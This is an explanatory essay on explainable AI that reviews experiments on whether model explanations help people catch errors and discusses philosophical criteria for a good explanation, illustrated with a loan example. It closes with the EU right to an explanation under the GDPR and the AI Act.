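In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) studied behaviour directly in four experiments, in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but only some people saw the model's formula, a weighted sum of either two or eight features.

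People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, so in that sense they understood it. But they followed it no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, although doing so would have improved their estimates. In the first experiment they rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but this did not show in their decisions.

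The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

An estimate close to the model's can mean that someone took its advice or that she agreed with it from the start. To separate these, the third experiment asked for an estimate before people saw the prediction, u₁, and another afterwards, u₂. If m is the model's prediction, the weight of advice is

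|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and moves to $1,000,000 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. This weight also did not differ meaningfully between people who saw the two-feature formula and people who saw the eight-feature black box. However, people who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because making their own estimates first had helped them notice the unusual apartments. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out unusual apartments almost removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula.

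### When people simply copy a better model

In many earlier experiments, people did better with an explained model than they did alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the models alone would have done even better. In one experiment, people classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with 51.1 per cent accuracy alone and 74.6 per cent with the explained model, while the model alone scored 87.0 per cent.

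Such a gain does not require any skill in judging the model. If people copy its answer in a randomly chosen share s of cases and otherwise use their own judgement, their accuracy is

s × m + (1 − s) × h

where m is the model's accuracy and h is their own. Copying the model on about 65 per cent of the hotel reviews would produce the observed score. If m and h are equal, however, random copying changes nothing, and people can improve only by choosing well when to follow the model.

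Bansal and colleagues therefore selected questions on which the model was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw the model's answer and its confidence, while others also saw explanations, such as words highlighted by LIME or arguments written by a person.

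On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the model 84 per cent. People who saw the model's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw highlighted words reached 88 per cent. Adding explanations to the answer and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, explaining the answer made people more accurate when the model was wrong, possibly because most people could recognise those mistakes without help.

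The researchers also tried showing people the case for the second-best answer whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with the model less on those questions, but they did not become significantly more accurate, perhaps because they could doubt an answer without knowing the right one.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference, though there were too few experiments to show whether explanations helped with some kinds of AI and not others.

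Relative skill mattered much more. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also judge better when to follow the AI. If so, explanations are least likely to help the people who most need them, because people who know little about a task are less able to recognise a bad explanation.

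### Clinicians and a biased model

*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* expressed the hope that explanations would help clinicians catch a model's errors, mostly systematic ones. Jabbour and colleagues later tested this on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Half saw only a model's predictions, and the other half also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the predictions.

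Each clinician saw some predictions from an ordinary model and some from one the researchers had deliberately biased. Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicts pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older.

Without a model, clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. The heat maps recovered about two of the eleven points lost, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A modest benefit is possible, but even the top of that range would leave clinicians less accurate than with no model.

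Smaller studies have also found that clinicians gain from a model's predictions but not measurably from explanations of them. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, predictions raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2 to 72.3 per cent. Adding explanations increased trust and confidence but did not significantly improve accuracy further. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who scored 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with predictions and 88.5 per cent with both predictions and saliency maps. The gain from adding the maps was not significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias.

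*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of diagnosing genetic syndromes from photographs, provides tentative evidence of better results. After a wrong prediction, participants' confidence fell by 0.154 with explanations and by 0.056 without them. After a right one, it rose by 0.409 with explanations and by 0.296 without them. The standard errors were large, however, and wrong predictions misled some people in both groups.

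### Language models that give reasons

Language models usually give reasons for their answers, even when nobody asks. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them answers from a fictional assistant. The researchers varied whether an answer was right, whether it came with reasons, and whether it came with links to sources.

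Reasons made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Links made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones, though reasons increased acceptance of right answers more. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the reasons contradicted themselves than when the reasons were consistent or absent. But this last finding comes from only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

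Radiologists seem to have benefited more from a language model's reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases. One group worked alone. The others saw either an answer from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or an answer with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw an answer with little or no explanation. The list brought no significant gain. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still chose it between 63 and 80 per cent of the time.

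Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors, but their figures only weakly support this. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75 per cent when it did not, so the radiologists who saw the reasoning also got better advice. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice about 30 per cent of the time with the reasoning and 31 per cent with the plain answer. The advantage of the reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for whether GPT-4 was right. It was no longer significant when the researchers kept only cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, though this left fewer cases in which its help could matter.

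In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier review for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI working alone (by 0.35). This time, experiments in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over people alone. The explanations could have helped people judge the AI, or they could have led people to copy a better model more often. The experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the reviewers checked only small samples of their work.

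### Why explanations mislead and when they help

An explanation can help someone spot an error only if it tends to look different when the model is wrong. Suppose a model is wrong 20 per cent of the time and gives plausible reasons for 90 per cent of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. After someone reads plausible reasons, the chance of an error is still 20 per cent, although she may feel more certain. Now suppose that the reasons contradict themselves in 25 per cent of wrong answers and 2 per cent of right ones. If she notices a contradiction, the chance that the answer is wrong rises to

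0.2 × 0.25 / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 76 per cent

Three-quarters of the wrong answers would still contain no contradiction to notice.

A plausible explanation can persuade people who do not examine it. Kim and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often judge an explanation by its fluency, or assume that a system is trustworthy because it offers one. People also prefer longer and more detailed explanations, and developers train language models on people's preferences.

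Too much detail about a model can keep people from noticing its errors. In the first two apartment experiments, people who saw all eight of the model's weights were the worst at guessing its predictions and made the least accurate estimates for ordinary apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the results, but it fits their later finding that a note about unusual apartments helped.

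Other explanations give the user nothing to check. A heat map over the lungs shows which areas a network relied on but not how it interpreted them, and a doctor who is unsure whether the patient has pneumonia cannot use the map to decide. *To explain or not to explain?* raises the same concern as London, that clinicians will mistake correlations for causes. Some post hoc methods also misrepresent what the model used. More faithful methods would not fully solve the problem, though, because the apartment formula described the model exactly and people still missed the model's mistake.

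The more successful designs gave people a way to judge the model's answer independently of its explanation. With a link, a reader can compare the answer with another source. If she makes her own estimate beforehand, she can compare that with the prediction. Warnings about unusual cases help her decide which ones to check, though somebody must first work out which cases are unusual. These aids may help even if she doesn't know how the model works.

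### Users, developers and auditors

Regulatory guidance has called for explanations to protect against model errors. On this evidence, a hospital should test an explanation with its own clinicians, on cases where the model is wrong, before counting it as a safeguard. Most of the experiments were short, and many used online workers with little at stake, so people who work with one model for months might learn to use its explanations better, though that would also need testing.

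Developers and auditors use explanations differently from clinicians. A clinician has limited time to decide about one patient. The Pittsburgh team was reviewing a whole model, so it could read the asthma rule, consult doctors about it, and correct the rule for every future patient. An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on snow can test the classifier on new pictures before anyone uses it. A method that usually reveals nothing may still be worth using if it occasionally helps her find a serious fault. But explanations can mislead even people who have expertise and time. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much when deciding whether to deploy them.

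## What makes an explanation adequate?

People may like an explanation and trust the model more because of it, without getting any better at judging the model's advice. Philosophers and computer scientists have therefore proposed other standards. These standards often serve different purposes, so an explanation that meets one can fail another, even when the model is very simple.

### Two correct answers to a refused applicant

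Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera gave an example in 2021 of a lender whose model approves a loan if

salary + 5 × savings ≥ 225,000

An applicant earns $75,000 and has saved $25,000. Her total is 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000, so the lender refuses her.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (Buijsman, 2022) discusses the form that Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed, in which all other inputs stay the same. The lender could tell the applicant that it would have approved her if she had earned $100,000, since 100,000 + 125,000 = 225,000.

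But a higher salary would also affect her savings. Suppose she saves 30 per cent of any rise. A rise of r then adds r + 5 × 0.3r = 2.5r to her total, and she needs another 25,000, so a rise of $10,000 is enough. She would earn $85,000, have $28,000 in savings, and reach exactly 225,000.

Both answers are correct. The first is true of the model, which treats salary and savings as separate entries. The second is better advice because it accounts for how one affects the other in her life. If she relied on the first, she might hold out for a rise two and a half times as large as she needs.

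Ignoring causes can also make a target too low. Suppose the better-paid job is in an expensive city, where her savings fall by ten cents for every extra dollar she earns. At $100,000 she would have $22,500 saved and a total of 212,500, so the lender would refuse her again. She would need to earn $125,000 for approval.

Karimi and colleagues conclude that people need causal knowledge for recourse, the ability to reverse an unfavourable decision by their own actions. But they admit that "in practice, the underlying causal model is rarely known", as Páez notes in *Axe the X in XAI*. The lender can confirm the $100,000 figure by running its model, but the $85,000 figure depends on a guess about how much this applicant would save.

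Neither answer explains whether she would repay, which is what the lender is trying to predict. Her salary affects her savings, and both affect the model's decision, but reaching 225,000 might not make her more likely to repay.

Another counterfactual explanation is that the applicant would qualify at her present salary if she had $30,000 in savings. Developers usually choose the explanation with the smallest change, but which change is smallest depends on how they measure it. In dollars, $5,000 more in savings is a smaller change than $25,000 more in salary. But if applicants' salaries typically vary by $30,000 and their savings by $5,000, the salary change is smaller relative to typical variation (0.83, compared with 1 for savings). Páez sees no principled way to choose between such measures.

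### Faithfulness and robustness

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. Rudin relies on this criterion when she rejects post hoc explanations of opaque models. Telling the applicant that the lender refused her because of her age would be unfaithful, since the model does not use age. Anyone who knows the lender's formula can check this, but for a large network there is usually no known correct explanation to compare with.

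Schuster and Boge therefore propose two kinds of robustness that people can check without knowing the correct explanation. One concerns a single method. Let z be a case, made up of an input and the model's output, and let X(z) be the method's explanation of it. If d′ measures the distance between cases and d the distance between explanations, the method must satisfy

if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ

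if d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′

In words, similar cases should receive similar explanations, and different cases should receive different ones. The thresholds depend on the context. Two different cases may sometimes deserve the same explanation, so Schuster and Boge also allow a weaker version of the second condition, in which this happens only with a low probability λ:

Pr[d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < Δ | d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′] < λ

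One proposed criterion for an adequate explanation is explanation method robustness. It would rule out some saliency maps that change when researchers add the same constant to every input, even though the network's prediction stays the same. It would also rule out maps that look alike for two very different predictions, and maps that hardly change when researchers randomise the network's weights.

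Explanatory robustness concerns agreement between methods that have the same goal. Let X̂ be a second method and φ a way of translating its explanations into the form the first one uses. Then

d(X(z), φ(X̂(z))) < ε

if d′(z₁, z₂) > γ, then d(X(z₁), φ(X̂(z₂))) > ε*

The first line requires the two methods to agree about the same case. The second guards against methods that agree regardless of the case, as two programs that only trace outlines would. Schuster and Boge hold that agreement between methods should count as evidence only after each method has met the single-method conditions.

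A disagreement between two explanation methods counts against either of them only if both were meant to answer the same question. One method might recommend that the applicant earn $25,000 more and another that the applicant save $5,000 more, and both would be right.

### Could the explanation turn out to be wrong?

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, want explanations that people derive from XAI to be testable, especially explanations of the world. An explanation must be precise enough that someone can state the conditions that would refute it. They compare explanations without such conditions to "just so stories" in evolutionary biology, where an ingenious person can always invent an advantage for any trait.

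Their main historical example is scurvy. In the eighteenth century the naval surgeon James Lind showed in a trial that lemons cured it, and the British navy later gave sailors a daily ration. But the remedy kept failing for more than a century, because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. The discovery of vitamin C explained these failures and led to a cheap synthetic remedy.

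To judge a test, Boge and Mosig use a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains new evidence E, which Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger developed:

[P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

All the probabilities take earlier evidence into account. The measure runs from −1, when H would perfectly explain the absence of E, to 1, when H perfectly explains E. Suppose two hypotheses about scurvy are equally probable before boiled juice is tested. One is that a compound destroyed by boiling cures it, and the other is that any citrus juice does. If boiled juice has a 95 per cent chance of failing on the first hypothesis and a 5 per cent chance on the second, then when it fails the first scores (0.95 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9 and the second scores −0.9. Both hypotheses explained why fresh lemons worked, but the failure of boiled juice favours the first and counts strongly against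 the second.

The same approach can apply to a heat map. Suppose a network identifies tumours in images of tissue, and a pathologist thinks that the regions it relies on contain immune cells. She can check by staining the tissue for those cells. Finding more images in which the map looks plausible would be a much weaker test. In a real example, Guo and colleagues (2022) interpreted AlphaFold 2's confidence about each part of a protein as a measure of how rigid that part is, and compared this with physical simulations.

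The scurvy case shows that explaining the world is valuable, but it is weaker evidence that a model's workings need explaining. London could also reply that the navy should have tested each new way of preparing the juice. This is true, although knowing about vitamin C would have helped people judge which preparations to suspect.

A test also has to be demanding. Watson (2021), in *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, requires explanations to be causal, suited to a purpose and "severely tested". The philosopher Deborah Mayo developed the idea of a severe test, which a claim would probably fail if it were false. Suppose a lender claims that marital status does not affect its decisions, but it changes the decision for 2 per cent of applicants. An auditor who switches this entry in 20 randomly chosen applications has a 67 per cent chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing no change. With 200 applications, the chance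 is 1.8 per cent, so only the larger test would give much reason to believe the lender's claim if it passed.

LIME and SHAP, as people usually use them, do poorly by this criterion because their explanations come without any estimate of how often they are wrong. Anchors, a later method by the researchers who developed LIME, gives a rule and estimates how often the model's output stays the same in similar cases that satisfy the rule.

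### Which questions does the explanation answer?

Buijsman, following Woodward, requires an explanation of an output to include a generalisation that also covers at least one case with a different output. Knowing that a window would have survived a slower baseball is helpful only because it suggests the rule that a ball above a certain speed breaks glass. The window would also have survived if the Earth had been much heavier, since the ball would have fallen short, but few people would learn anything from this without knowing the physics.

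The applicant could likewise infer the wrong rule from the $100,000 figure. If she thinks that everyone who earns $100,000 gets a loan, she will be wrong about a person with that salary and $10,000 in savings, whose total is 150,000. She could work out the result in both cases from the lender's formula.

Buijsman's criterion rules out single counterfactuals, saliency maps and rankings of important features as full explanations, though he still considers them useful for inspecting a model. A method called LORE comes closer to meeting the criterion. One of its explanations gives a rule for refusing clerks under 26 who have an income of 800 and no car, and adds that an income above 900 would change the result. But it doesn't cover incomes between 800 and 900. In an experiment with advice about insulin doses, people who saw a rule were better than people with no explanation at identifying the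 deciding factor, but not at predicting later advice. People who saw two counterfactual cases did no better at either task.

The range of cases an explanation covers also depends on how abstract it is. One image classifier labelled a picture of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but labelled it correctly when the shovel was red or blue. "The picture is mostly yellow" probably explains more of the classifier's behaviour than a list of yellow pixels, because other arrangements of yellow would presumably have the same effect. Buijsman adds that an explanation can be too abstract, for example when it lumps together factors that have nothing to do with the case.

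In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) draws on research into how people explain their decisions to each other, and argues that designers should account for the biases and social expectations people bring to explanations. For example, people expect an explanation to address the kind of contrast van Fraassen described. The applicant wants to know why the lender refused her rather than approved her, but SHAP normally compares the model's output for her with its average output.

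Suppose the average applicant earns $70,000 and has saved $24,000, for a total of 190,000. Compared with that average, the refused applicant gets a credit of +5,000 for her salary and +5,000 for her savings. Both credits are correct and suggest that she did well, but they do not explain the refusal, because the relevant comparison is with 225,000.

In an example of Watson's, two people with identical medical records need different explanations. Bert and Ernie both want to lower their risk of diabetes, but Bert refuses to eat less carbohydrate and Ernie refuses to eat less fat. Watson's method chooses comparison cases to suit what each man is willing to do, so it credits the inputs differently for each of them. Watson also lets the person asking set limits on how inaccurate, complicated or irrelevant an explanation may be.

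This kind of fit makes explanations more useful, but it also gives the person choosing the contrast some power over what the explanation reveals. A lender that wanted to hide a questionable rule could choose a contrast in which the rule made no difference.

### What can people do with it?

Andreas Holzinger and colleagues introduced the term "causability" in 2019 for the degree to which an explanation helps a human expert reach causal understanding. They modelled it on usability, so it depends partly on who is using the explanation. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, write that a medical explanation should enable a doctor to reason about causes, compare the output with what she knows about the disease, and ask what a different treatment would do. A heat map that doesn't help her do these things has low causability, even if it is faithful to the model.

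Páez would prefer to stop talking about explanation in AI and ask whether people understand a model, which they show by using it successfully. Following Henk de Regt, Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, he counts correct what-if inferences as a sign of understanding, along with the ability to fix, improve or exploit a system. What counts as success depends on the user and the task, but researchers can observe it. They often haven't done so, and a survey Páez cites found that only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations tested them on users.

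Páez's criterion would rule out methods that leave people unable to anticipate a model's next output, as saliency maps did in one experiment he describes. It would allow a simplified stand-in for the model, such as a short decision tree, that is false in some details but "true enough" to use. But people can use an explanation successfully without understanding the model. The loan applicant may get her loan by earning $100,000, as she was told, and not know that $85,000 would have been enough. To avoid this problem, Páez has to test people on several questions, including some that the explanation did not directly answer.

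Mattioli and Pelillo propose three principles for explanations in medicine. Explanations must support intervention, because doctors want to change the course of a disease. They must also suit the people who receive them. A doctor may need causes and probabilities, a patient may need a clear account in plain language, and a regulator may need evidence for an audit. Finally, developers must test whether an explanation increases justified trust, rather than infer it from the model's accuracy or users' satisfaction.

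Mattioli and Pelillo apply the three principles to a breast cancer classifier that comes with heat maps, and find that the maps meet none of them. They prefer a system for detecting pneumonia that makes small changes to a chest X-ray until the model's diagnosis changes. Its developers also tested it on users and measured trust separately from satisfaction.

The edited X-rays answer a contrastive question, but they fit the principle about intervention less well than Mattioli and Pelillo suggest. Editing a bright patch out of an X-ray doesn't show whether an antibiotic would clear it.

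### The loan under each criterion

The table compares the two answers with a third, in which the lender simply gives the applicant its approval rule.

| Criterion | "You needed to earn $100,000" | "Earn $85,000 and save 30% of the rise" | The approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Correct if savings stay fixed | Correct about the model if she saves that much | Correct and complete |
| Explanation method robustness | Met: small changes in her finances change the figure slightly | Met, for a fixed saving rate | Met for the model as a whole |
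| Explanatory robustness | Another method may suggest saving $5,000 more | Methods must assume the same saving rate | Any correct method gives an equivalent rule |
| Testability | The lender can run the model | Also needs evidence about her saving | The lender can run the model |
| Severe testing | Easy | Hard, because few people share her circumstances | Easy with many varied cases |
| Range of what-if questions | One | One, with two linked changes | All questions about the model |
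| Contrast and fit | Explains refusal rather than approval | Also suits someone planning what to do | She must work out the contrast |
| Causability | Low: leaves out the effect of salary on savings | Higher: includes that effect | Low without outside knowledge |
| Success in use | She may aim too high, or too low if her savings fall | Good if the saving rate is right | Good if she can predict her own savings |
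| The three medical principles, applied to lending | Weak support for action | Better support for action; trust still needs testing | Suits an auditor; trust still needs testing |

None of the three is best in every row. Here the lender could give her both the rule and the advice, because the rule fits on one line. If she knows she usually saves 20 per cent of a rise, she can work out that she needs to earn $87,500. With a large network, the lender would probably have no rule that short to offer.

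### Where the criteria conflict

The philosopher and computer scientist Anders Søgaard, whom Schuster and Boge quote, describes a trade-off between how faithful an explanation is and how easy it is to understand. The most faithful explanation of a network is a complete description of it, which nobody can understand. He suggests minimising a weighted sum of an explanation's size and its disagreement with the model.

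Suppose a one-line explanation of a lender's model gives the wrong decision for 4 per cent of applicants, while a ten-line explanation is always right. If each line counts as much as λ percentage points of error, the total penalties are 4 + λ and 10λ, so the longer explanation is better when λ is below 0.44. A developer looking for faults would choose a low λ and a customer with little time would choose a higher one, but the mathematics does not determine the right value for either.

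The sum also does not show who receives the wrong account. An error of 4 per cent means that the one-line account is false for one applicant in 25. An explanation of an individual decision can avoid part of this problem by leaving things out. A lender with a special rule for farmers can omit that rule when writing to a nurse without telling her anything untrue. Shortening an explanation conflicts with faithfulness only when it makes the explanation wrong about something the person wants to know.

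Robustness can also conflict with faithfulness. In the earlier model, where extra income stops raising the score at £30,000, applicants who earn £29,900 and £30,100 have nearly the same income and score, but an extra £1,000 would help the first a little and the second not at all. A method that correctly reports the slope at each income gives them very different explanations, so it fails the requirement that similar cases receive similar explanations, while a method that smooths out the difference in slope passes. The thresholds could allow for this, but setting them properly requires knowing where the model's slope changes.

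Agreement between methods is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose three methods are each wrong in 20 per cent of cases. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together in only 0.8 per cent of cases (0.2³). If all their errors come from a shared flaw, such as testing the model on the same unrealistic inputs, they will all be wrong together in 20 per cent of cases, and using three is no better than using one. Schuster and Boge's requirement that explanations differ between cases would expose methods that ignore the model, but a shared error that varied from case to case could still pass.

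When the criteria conflict, it seems reasonable to prioritize the direct tests that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. If three explanation methods indicate that a lender's model does not use marital status, but changing that entry changes the model's decisions, an auditor should rely on the test result.

### Why people may be owed reasons

These criteria concern what makes an explanation good, but some people also have a moral claim to receive one. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases this claim on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their own interests to those who make decisions about them. This interest matters most in institutions that have power over people and are hard to avoid, such as courts, employers and much of the credit system.

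A reliable model does not satisfy this interest, because an accuracy rate doesn't show a person whether the model was right about her. Some explanations don't show this either. Suppose the refused applicant has saved $52,000, but a clerk typed $25,000. Her true total is 75,000 + 5 × 52,000 = 335,000, far above the threshold. If the lender tells her only that she needed to earn $100,000, she will not discover the mistake, although the statement is true of the model and the data it received. She needs to know which figures the lender used and how they counted toward the decision.

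People also need explanations before a decision, because advice given after a refusal comes too late to help them plan. Someone who knows that the lender values a dollar of savings five times as much as a dollar of salary can decide whether to delay buying a car.

Vredenburgh argues for two kinds of explanation. The applicant would learn from a causal explanation which rule and facts led to the refusal, and from a normative one why the lender considers that rule justified. She could accept the causal explanation but reject the normative one, for example because she thinks valuing savings so highly is unfair to people who support their parents.

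The model itself cannot provide a justification of this kind. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* considers, among others, the view that giving someone's reasons for a decision means showing what seemed good about it from the decision-maker's point of view. This assumes a decision-maker with recognisable beliefs and concerns, which an opaque model lacks. The paper concludes that people should treat the outputs of XAI methods as something other than reasons, such as causal explanations, because calling them reasons may lead users to expect too much and rely on the model too heavily. The lender's managers, however, do have beliefs and concerns, and they can be asked to defend their choice to use the model even if nobody can interpret its weights.

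One objection is that explaining every decision costs money and helps some people manipulate the system. Vredenburgh thinks these drawbacks are tolerable, given how much is at stake for the people affected. Someone could also object that independent auditors would protect applicants better than explanations many of them will not understand. Auditors can find patterns that no individual applicant could see, such as higher error rates for one group. But they are unlikely to notice that a clerk reversed two digits in one woman's file, an error she would notice immediately if her explanation included the number.

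Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whom Páez cites, argue that helping people understand a decision is ethically better than only telling them how to change it. The loan example partly supports this view. "Earn $85,000" is the most useful advice for an applicant who accepts the rule, but it gives her no way to object to the rule.

### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers disagreed for years over whether this was a right to an explanation. The EU Court of Justice settled much of the dispute on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22).

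A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, judged her credit insufficient. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible to her, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

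A company may object that the explanation would reveal trade secrets. It must then give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot set a general rule that excludes access to such information.

These requirements resemble several of the philosophical criteria. The explanation must be faithful to what the company actually did with the data, and the person must be able to grasp it. A counterfactual explanation may satisfy the Court if it is informative enough for the person to understand and challenge the decision. In the loan example, the lender could probably comply by giving its one-line rule and the figures it used. The Court asked for an explanation of the decision and did not address the causes of the predicted event, so nothing in the judgment requires the lender to work out how a rise would affect her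 savings, or to show that savings cause people to repay.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is only partly automated. It covers decisions that organisations make using the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's third annex, including systems for assessing people's credit. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

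Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 an amending law took effect that postpones the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For the kinds of system listed in the third annex, the new date is 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so a lawyer could argue that it has applied since August 2026. But the right depends on a system counting as high-risk, so a borrower may have to wait until December 2027 to be sure of it. Until then, she can rely more safely on the data protection law that the Court interpreted in 2025.
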